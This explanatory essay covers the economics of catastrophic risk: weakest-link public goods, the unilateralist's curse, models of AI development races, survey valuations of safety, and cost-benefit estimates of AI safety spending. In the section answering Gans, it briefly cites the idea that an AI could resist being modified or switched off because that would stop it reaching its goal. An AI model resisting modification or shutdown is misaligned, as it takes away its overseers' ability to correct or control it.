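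Developing a new vaccine depends on a single best effort. One country may gain enough from the vaccine to pay the whole cost, as Barrett says the United States did with polio. If a disease afflicts only poor countries, no single country may be able or willing to pay, so several must share the cost. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on aggregate effort, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, and an agreement needs enforcement.

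Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that still has the disease can reinfect the rest. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in this category. A country that guards its own laboratories well can still suffer from a pathogen released elsewhere, so he expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

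A weakest-link good can be easy or hard to supply, depending on what the last country wants. Suppose every country but one has eliminated smallpox. If the last country gains more from eliminating it than it spends, because it can then stop vaccinating, countries face only a coordination problem. Each will do its part if it expects the others to. If the last country would still rather not pay, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not contributing whatever the others do, though all would gain if everyone contributed. (The two households that went without a safety valve were in one.)

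Barrett judges that smallpox was mostly a coordination problem, but some poor countries couldn't afford to eliminate the disease. Other countries provided about $100 million over roughly ten years, and the world has since saved about $1.35 billion a year, at 1967 prices. Even so, the campaign nearly failed. Threatening the countries that still had smallpox would have made little sense if they simply lacked money.

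### Ten operators

Suppose ten companies each run a plant with a 0.1 percent chance per year of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. If accidents at different plants are independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

where pᵢ is the risk at plant i. This comes to about 1 percent a year. Now suppose one company becomes careless and its risk rises to 5 percent.

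| Situation | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| All ten at 0.1% | 1.00% |
| One at 5%, nine at 0.1% | 5.85% |
| The nine careful companies halve their risk | 5.43% |
| Only the careless company halves its risk | 3.37% |
| All ten halve their risk | 2.94% |
| The careless company returns to 0.1% | 1.00% |

Over ten years, the careless company raises the chance of a catastrophe from about 10 percent to about 45 percent. The other nine can do little about this through their own precautions. Even if their plants were perfectly safe, the yearly risk would still be 5 percent.

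When plants' risks are small and independent, the total risk is nearly their sum, so cutting one plant's risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the total by about the same amount whichever plant does it. The case therefore only resembles a weakest-link good. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the nine careful companies would achieve nothing by halving their risk, whereas here they lower the total by 0.42 percentage points.

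The same effort achieves more at the careless plant than at a careful one. If halving the risk costs every company the same, the money removes 2.5 percentage points at the careless plant and 0.05 at a careful one, a fiftieth as much. Economists call goods of this sort weaker-link goods. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives dyke building and atmospheric monitoring as examples.

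The best policy is therefore close to the one for a weakest link. A standard that capped each company's risk at 0.1 percent would affect only the careless company and bring the total back to 1 percent. Telling all ten companies to halve their risk would cost the careful ones money and leave the total at nearly 3 percent. Letting each town choose its own standard wouldn't work either, because an accident in one town would harm all the others. Standards may still need to differ somewhat between plants if precautions cost much more at some than at others.

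The standard has to be right, though. If a mistake in it raised the risk at all ten plants to 5 percent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40 percent. This is a reason to set a minimum level of safety but let companies reach it in different ways, as a performance standard does, so that one bad design doesn't spread to every plant.

The careless company may be poor. A fine won't help much if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay, so the government has to close the plant or help pay for its precautions. The other companies could also help. If a catastrophe would cost each of them $10 billion, bringing the careless company's annual risk back to 0.1 percent is worth about $486 million a year to each. But each would prefer the other eight to pay, so the help is itself a public good. Regular help also gives companies a reason to become careless, so it works best for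 a company that can't afford precautions rather than one that refuses to take them.

### When one actor can do too much

Sometimes one person acts when nobody should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne version of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think it is too dangerous to publish, but one member disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

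None of these scientists is selfish. They all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what that is. The more people are able to act, the more likely it is that at least one of them overestimates the benefits. If V is the true value of an action, N is the number of people who could take it and F is the cumulative distribution of their errors, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action is

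P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the value by the most.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence first, or defer to the group even if they still disagree. They could also allow for their own likely mistake by asking what the action is probably worth, given that everyone else has decided against it. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, each of four people should act only if their own estimate of its value is above 1, rather than above zero.

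The principle has a drawback, since people who ignore a consensus are sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that the original paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support conformity. One of the original paper's examples, Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859, was a disaster, but the paper says it may be too soon to judge another, a magazine's publication of the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. The case for conformity is strongest when a mistake would be catastrophic and impossible to correct.

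Requiring everyone's consent would create the same curse in reverse, according to the paper, because any member of the group could then block a good action by underestimating its value. A safety treaty that needs every country's signature could be blocked this way.

One actor can also do too much without making any mistake. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, uses the example of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere. This is cheap enough that a single country that feels endangered could do it for the whole world. Countries are tempted to free ride on each other's emissions cuts, but with this method one country could become a "free driver" that sets the temperature for everyone else.

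Suppose nine countries want the planet cooled by different amounts. Eight want 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8 degrees, and the ninth wants 2 degrees. Without an agreement, the ninth country cools the planet until it is satisfied, so everyone gets 2 degrees. Weitzman proposed requiring a supermajority vote instead, and proved that in his model the right supermajority gives the best result for the world.

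If a degree too much cooling harms a country three times as much as a degree too little, more cooling is worthwhile only while at least three-quarters of the countries want it. Seven of the nine countries want more until the planet has cooled by 0.3 degrees. After that only six do, so the cooling stops there. But the vote needs enforcement, because the ninth country could still ignore the result and launch its own particles.

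### Racing towards a common danger

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending humanity. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and work continued. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, doubts that anyone could have calculated the risk so precisely, and notes that the designers of a later hydrogen bomb underestimated its power by more than half.

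Polborn's model explains how rivals who fear a catastrophe can still take large risks. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that harms every player equally. Whether a catastrophe occurs depends only on the loosest restrictions, so safety is a weakest-link good. If x is how loose a player's restrictions are, the player's chance of winning is xᵅ divided by the sum of xᵅ for all players. The higher α is, the more a small lead in x improves that chance.

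All players end up with the same restrictions, even if some care much less about winning. Once one player takes a risk, the others can match it without adding to the danger, and doing so improves their chances of winning. The player who most wants to win therefore sets the level of risk for everyone. A legal limit on that player would change what all the others do.

Polborn also gives a formula for the chance of a catastrophe when the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Suppose each player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. A single developer takes no risk at all, because it will win anyway. With two players the chance of a catastrophe is about 7 percent if α is 3, and 42 percent if α is 30. Neither would accept a 42 percent risk in exchange for certain victory. But whenever the two are equally cautious at a lower level of risk, each gains by being slightly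 less cautious than the other. (These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which every player is as reckless as possible.)

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. It also finds that learning about a rival's progress can make a race safer if the rival turns out to be far ahead or behind, and more dangerous if the rival is close.

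Polborn's most surprising result is that a catastrophe is usually more likely with two players than with ten. When α is 3, the chance falls from 7 percent with two players to under 3 percent with ten. A player who takes an extra step is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but would suffer just as much in a catastrophe however many rivals there are.

This result depends on the assumption in Polborn's model that all players face the same threshold, which makes ten equally cautious players no more dangerous than one. If their risks were independent, as in the example of the ten plants, ten players at 2.6 percent each would create a total risk of 23 percent, compared with 13 percent for two players at 6.7 percent each, though players might choose differently if they knew their risks were independent. Polborn's result is therefore a poor argument for adding competitors unless their technologies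 would all fail for the same reason.

A later paper co-written by Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), points the other way. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic.

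If one company employs all 1,000 engineers in an industry building AGI, it has no rival to beat and can put many of them on safety. If ten companies employ 100 each, every company can take business from the other nine by moving faster, so each shifts engineers from safety to speed. The same 1,000 engineers then reach AGI sooner, but with a higher chance of disaster.

When the number of companies racing to build AGI exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win while others are racing.

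The same critical number determines whether it helps to limit companies' resources, such as computing power. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few companies, because each can put more into both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with two or three companies. The paper finds that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project or a company's credible promise to slow down, which leads its rivals to slow down too.

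*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A laboratory that moves faster is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds. In the model, laboratories that race take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

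A laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because the others slow down only part of the way. In Gan's model, speed also affects the risk more than the computing power devoted to safety does. Requiring every laboratory to put a quarter of its computing power into safety would lower the risk only to about 54 percent.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition that would make laboratories race at that speed, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition is that strong. If the contest for the prize is removed first, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks by over 90 percent. The reduction is 69 percent if the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 25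 percent instead of 75.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a pause in AI development is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable, because a country could easily break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, replies that this is true only if the danger is small enough.

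In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by D. The winner loses control of its AI and causes a catastrophe with probability q. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose W is 10 and D is 90.

| What happens | Our payoff if q is 5% | Our payoff if q is 20% |
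|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only we build | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

With a 5 percent risk, building is better for us whatever the other side does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent risk, we should still build if the other side does, since −18 is better than −26. But if the other side doesn't build, we shouldn't either. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. It has one equilibrium in which both sides build and a better one in which neither does.

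The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when q, the risk of catastrophe, is greater than W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 50 percent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies, have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. By their own estimates, they may be in a stag hunt. A reader of the essay objected that someone who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age might value winning far more, which would raise the threshold.

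*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces companies to invest as fast as they can although they expect to lose by it. The table shows how this can happen, since both sides build at a loss whenever each expects the other to build. But they might not build if each could rely on the other to stop. The paper suggests that liability law might help. A company can't pay for the end of the world, but the same failure could also cause a smaller disaster that it would have to pay for.

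The essay's argument is convincing for a choice between building and not building, but companies can also choose how fast and how carefully to build. Someone who would never take a 20 percent risk to win might accept an extra 0.1 percent to get slightly ahead. In Polborn's model, this temptation leads companies to a high level of risk. An agreement to stop at a clear line could therefore hold without penalties, while an agreement to be reasonably careful would need constant enforcement. It may be difficult to find a line that companies couldn't profit from crossing by a small step.

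Each side also has to trust the other. In the example with a 20 percent risk, we should refrain only if we think the other side is at least 44 percent likely to refrain too. If q is 12 percent, the race is still a stag hunt, but the required likelihood rises to 81 percent. As the essay points out, how bad losing would be has no effect on whether the race is a stag hunt, but it does affect how much trust a pause requires. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required likelihood in the first example rises from 44 to 62 percent. Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret breakout is therefore a serious argument about inspection, even if he is wrong about the prisoner's dilemma.

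*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the second claim is right, a country that races because it distrusts its rival helps to cause the behaviour it fears.

Trust becomes harder to establish as the number of rival companies grows, because a pause is a weakest-link good. If each of nine rivals is 95 percent likely to keep to the pause, there is a 63 percent chance that all nine will. If inspections raised each rival's likelihood to 99 percent, the chance that all nine would keep to it would rise to 91 percent.

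## What safety from catastrophe is worth: surveys and calculations

How much a country should spend on inspections, vaccines or AI safety research depends on what the protection is worth to the people who get it. The Samuelson condition requires adding up what each of them would pay for a little more protection. Protection from a nuclear war has no market price because nobody sells it to individuals, so economists study what people pay, or say they would pay, to reduce small risks to their own lives.

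### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 roofers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year for $1,000 more pay. On average, one of them will die as a result, and together they will earn an extra $10 million. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people exchange money for small changes in risk, and nobody would accept that amount in return for certain death.

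Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by comparing the pay of jobs that differ in danger but are otherwise similar. They also look at what people spend on bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

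The same arithmetic works for a public programme. If each of 100,000 residents would pay $100 a year for safer roads that prevent two deaths a year, together they value the programme at $10 million a year, or $5 million per life saved.

Both methods have weaknesses. People who take dangerous jobs may not know the risks, or may mind them less than others do. People who answer surveys don't have to make the payments they are asked about, and most people find it hard to think about very small probabilities. Hultkrantz, Lindberg and Andersson (2005), in *The value of improved road safety*, tested such surveys in the Swedish city of Örebro. They asked some residents whether they would pay 1,000 kronor a year for a programme that would prevent 16 deaths and serious injuries a year, and asked others about paying the same for one that would prevent 8. About 25 percent said yes to the larger programme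 and 29 percent to the smaller.

If people will pay the same amount for half the protection, a researcher can double the estimated value of a life by asking about a programme half the size. Among the respondents most confident in their answers, slightly more accepted the larger programme than the smaller one, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

### A private device or a public programme

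Surveys have often found that people will pay less for a road improvement than for a device in their car that reduces their own risk equally. Johannesson, Johansson and O'Conor (1996), in *The Value of Private Safety versus the Value of Public Safety*, offered one group of car owners a safety device and another group better roads that would cut their risk by the same amount. The owners valued the device more highly. In theory, a selfish person should pay the same for either, and someone who also cares about other people's safety might pay more for the roads.

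Three later surveys in Örebro found the same thing. Andersson and Lindberg (2009) used answers from 1998, Hultkrantz and colleagues ran the second survey in 2004, and Svensson and Vredin Johansson (2007), in *Willingness to Pay for Private and Public Safety*, the third in 2006. The first two surveys were about eliminating the risk of death or serious injury on the city's roads, and the third was about halving it. Andersson, Levivier and Lindberg (2019) combined the results in *Private and public willingness to pay for safety*.

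| Year of survey | Answers compared | Would pay 1,000 kronor for the device | Would pay 1,000 kronor for the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 438 | 68% | 31% |
| 2004 | 438 | 48% | 25% |
| 2006 | 656 | 64% | 31% |

Across the three surveys, people would pay an average of 4,557 kronor a year (about €475) for the device and 2,218 kronor for the programme. The gap remained when Andersson and colleagues counted only people who were certain of their answers, so careless replies probably don't fully explain it.

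Selfishness doesn't explain why people valued public protection less than private protection. In the 1998 survey, they valued avoiding a death or serious injury at 26.2 million kronor when a device protected themselves, 36.6 million when it protected a child, and 13 million when a public programme protected everyone.

### Why people offer less for the programme

One possible explanation is that people free-ride by giving low figures, as Ben did under Lindahl prices. Hultkrantz and colleagues told some people that the programme would go ahead only if 70 percent of residents contributed, and that otherwise everyone would get their money back. This made no significant difference. The test was weak, though, because one person among 97,000 would hardly ever decide whether 70 percent contributed. Free-riding also makes more sense with a voluntary fee than with a tax, which people have to pay whatever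 they said in a survey.

Another explanation is distrust of government. People may doubt that the programme would work, or suspect that the money would go elsewhere. Svensson and Vredin Johansson found that age and attitudes to public and private provision explained part of the gap. People who thought individuals should pay for their own safety offered significantly more for the device than for the programme. Most other attitudes had weak effects.

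People may also offer less for public safety because they want to spare others the cost. Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, divided 1,200 Danes into six equal groups. One group was asked about road improvements funded by taxes on everyone, and would pay 969 Danish kroner a year per household to cut the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000. A second group was also told that everyone else would pay exactly what the improvements were worth to them. This group would pay 1,307 kroner, about 35 percent more.

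A third group guessed what most Danes would choose, and its guesses implied a value of only 466 kroner. People apparently held back because they didn't want to force others to pay for something they thought those others valued less. The others valued it about twice as much as people assumed.

The simplest explanation is that the surveys compared different things. "A safety device" and "a road safety programme" are both vague, and someone might prefer one for reasons unrelated to who pays. To avoid this, *Willingness to pay for private and public traffic safety improvements* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,022 Swedes about a phone app that would warn drivers of nearby cyclists and pedestrians. The app would halve the risk of an accident that sends a cyclist or pedestrian to the emergency room.

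People would pay about 12 kronor a month in tax for a free public version of the app, and the amount they would pay for a private version was not significantly different. They would pay less for the public version if a private company supplied it instead of the Swedish Transport Administration, which is hard to reconcile with distrust of public agencies. They would also pay less if everyone had to use the app. Yet they would pay the most, about 15 kronor, for sensors at road junctions, which nobody can opt out of.

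The last two explanations have the best evidence, because both studies changed one feature at a time and randomly assigned people to the versions. But neither study is conclusive. Only 14 percent of the people invited to the app survey took it, and only about 15 percent of those who answered thought it might influence policy. Distrust could also matter more in countries where people trust their government less than Swedes do.

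### Which value a government should use

The choice between private and public values can determine whether a programme goes ahead. If the averages from the 2004 survey held for all 97,000 people in urban Örebro, eliminating serious road accidents would be worth about 454 million kronor a year at the private value and 174 million at the public one. A programme costing 300 million would therefore be worth its cost only at the private value.

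Svensson and Vredin Johansson recommend asking about public programmes when the answers will guide public policy. That fits the Samuelson condition, since the good being valued is the public one. But the right correction depends on why the value given for public programmes is lower. If people dislike a programme because it is compulsory, that is a real loss and the government should count it. If they doubt that it will work, they are valuing a smaller cut in risk than the one on offer. And if they state lower values because they underestimate how much their neighbours care, as the Danish study suggests, adding up their answers will understate the programme's value.

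American agencies mostly value safety using estimates from wages, which reflect how much people value their own protection. Calculations about catastrophes usually start from the same estimates. If people would pay only half as much for public protection as for private protection, those calculations may put the value of preventing a catastrophe at twice what it should be.

### How much to spend on the risk from AI

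*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the value of a statistical life to the possibility that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones notes that many experts consider the risk from AI at least that large.

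In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on safety. At the end of a period of several years, AI causes extinction with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't, the person goes on to enjoy a future worth V. With u(c) for the satisfaction from consumption and β for the discount on the future, the person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

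Another dollar of safety costs the satisfaction that the dollar would otherwise have bought, and reduces the chance of losing the future. At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

This is the first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns it into a formula for s, the share of income to spend on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c)c)

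The first factor, η, is how well the spending works. Jones suggests at least 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level. The second factor, δ, is the risk itself, which Jones takes to be 1 percent over two decades. The third is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 per person a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent.

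The full version lets these factors change as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent over the next ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

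| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation the size of today's population | 29.5% |

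Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest.

Spending is not worthwhile when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model, this happens roughly when

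ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what removing all the removable risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and if the risk were 0.1 percent, it would be 0.3. In both cases the model recommends spending nothing.

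### A problem with the units

These percentages are too high by the paper's own figures. In the baseline case, removing all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures the value of life in years of income but spending as a share of ten years' income. When both are in years of income, the first dollar in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The 1.8 percent needs the same correction, since it should cover the whole period, not each year. The average of 8.1 percent would fall too.

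Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile. If the risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected model recommends spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the questions did not limit the risk to the next ten years. Early spending could also be much more effective than the baseline assumes, because a year's GDP is a huge sum and the cheapest precautions would come first. Jones concludes that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That could still be right, but only if the risk is higher or precautions are cheaper than the baseline assumes.

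### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper at a conference, doubts the danger itself. He takes the basic argument to be that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it believed they threatened its existence. He replies that AI is so valuable to people that they aren't slowing it down, so he sees little reason for them to threaten it or for it to kill them. On this view, AI becomes dangerous in this way only if it stops being economically useful.

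The argument covers only one route to disaster. Jones also worries about people using AI to design a virus deadlier than smallpox, and Gans agrees that malicious use deserves more attention. Even for superintelligent AI, usefulness may not be enough protection, because companies routinely modify and replace their most profitable products. Shulman and Thornley note that an AI could have reason to resist being modified or switched off, since either could stop it from achieving its goal.

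Gans briefly raises a more serious objection, that the only known way to reduce this risk is to slow AI down dramatically. If so, safety mainly means giving up whatever AI would have contributed in the meantime, including new medicines. Jones's model instead assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that people can buy safety separately.

At the same conference, according to Gans, Judy Chevalier calculated that society's spending on asteroid protection implies a value of life of about $750,000, not $10 million. At that value, optimal spending in the baseline case would be zero even under Jones's uncorrected formula. But the calculation assumes that governments spend the right amount on asteroid protection. Because this protection is a public good for the whole world, the theory predicts that governments spend too little on it, so low spending is weak evidence of how much people value their lives.

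### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

Philosophers known as longtermists argue for preventing extinction mainly because extinction would keep an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept those sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

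They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next century: 10 percent for a catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17 percent chance of at least one such event, or 1.85 percent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

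The paper proposes a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. It estimates that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the package would cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

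The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. Their package would break even at about 0.06. It would cut each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, whereas in Jones's baseline case $400 billion would cut it by about 0.005. Shulman and Thornley's package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, where cheap precautions may be easier to find. But the elevenfold difference in assumed effectiveness largely explains why their calculation supports the spending and Jones's, once corrected, does not.

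Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. This part of the case is probably the most convincing for a finance ministry because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

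### One country and the whole world

In Jones's model, N people each spend x on safety, and the risk depends on the total, Nx:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how effective each dollar is. The best level of spending satisfies

e^(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(c)

The right-hand side includes N because the Samuelson condition sums the benefits over everyone. A dollar from one person lowers the risk for all N people, so its total value is N times its value to the person who pays. Someone who counted only their own benefit would have α in place of αN and would stop spending much sooner. Jones sets N to 1 to simplify the arithmetic, which makes this step easy to miss.

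A country that counts only the benefits to its own citizens makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose ten equal countries face a common risk, and eliminating it would be worth $1 trillion to each. Each $500 billion spent in any country halves the remaining risk.

| Who decides | Benefits counted | Total spending | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country for itself | $1 trillion | About $236 billion | 72% |
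| All ten together | $10 trillion | About $1.9 trillion | 7% |

Once one country has spent $236 billion on protection, none of the other nine gains enough from another dollar of spending to justify paying for it alone. Total spending is therefore about an eighth of what it should be, even though each government has correctly weighed the costs and benefits for its own people.

In an example from Shulman and Thornley, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States, so it fails an American cost-benefit test. It would pass if partner countries gained at least another $354 billion and agreed to share the cost.

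AI companies' decisions also involve large externalities, so Jones expects an inefficient outcome without government intervention and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis usually considers one project at a time. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that this method can give the wrong answer for catastrophes. Suppose a society faces three, and averting any one of them would be worth 40 percent of its income and cost 35 percent. Each project passes the cost-benefit test on its own, but together they would cost 105 percent of income. Paying for the first also makes the society poorer, so it can afford less for the second.

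Protection from a pandemic is worth less to people who will probably die in a nuclear war first, but Jones argues that other existential risks are too small to change the results much. The costs of reducing different risks also interact, and this matters more. The effect is negligible for a package like Shulman and Thornley's, whose total cost over ten years is about 1.4 percent of one year's American GDP. But if AI, pandemics and nuclear war each seemed to justify spending 15 percent of GDP a year, a government would have to assess them together.

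### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman raised a more basic doubt in 2009, that the expected harm from catastrophe could be infinite. Suppose there is a 1-in-2,000 chance that a disaster halves everyone's consumption, a 1-in-4,000 chance that it leaves a quarter, a 1-in-8,000 chance that it leaves an eighth, and so on without end. Suppose also that each halving of consumption roughly doubles the harm. Each possibility is half as likely as the one before but about twice as bad, so each adds about the same amount to the expected harm. The total is therefore infinite, and a society should apparently give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly.

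Weitzman's dismal theorem applies to risks with "fat tails", where extreme outcomes don't become unlikely fast enough to make up for how bad they are. Weitzman argued that people can't rule out such tails for climate change because they have so little experience of extreme warming. According to *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), he concluded that cost-benefit analysis can't assess such risks.

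William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society can't learn about the danger and act in time. People don't behave as if the second condition were true. They cross roads and accept slightly dangerous jobs, so they place a finite value on avoiding death.

The theorem doesn't apply to the calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley because they use such a value. The worst outcome for a person in these calculations is death, valued at a loss of $7 million or $10 million. Nordhaus's reply therefore seems right for risks to the lives of people alive today. Weitzman's warning still has some force, because the result depends heavily on the probability of the worst outcome, which nobody can estimate well.

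### Are people averse to catastrophes as such?

Multiplying lives lost by a fixed value per life treats 1,000 deaths in one accident as being as bad as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Many people assume the public fears the single accident more. If they are right, a government should spend extra on preventing catastrophes.

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the option in which deaths are less bunched together when the expected number of deaths is the same. The US president and vice president avoid flying together so that one crash can't kill both. But a family might sensibly prefer to share a plane, because flying separately makes it more likely that some will die and leave the others grieving.

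Most of the evidence is against catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic option, 3 show aversion to it and 3 are mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. The single accident seemed worse to 20 percent of them, and the separate accidents to 67 percent. In another study, more than 70 percent of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that kill one person to reducing accidents that kill 300, even though the second choice would have saved more lives.

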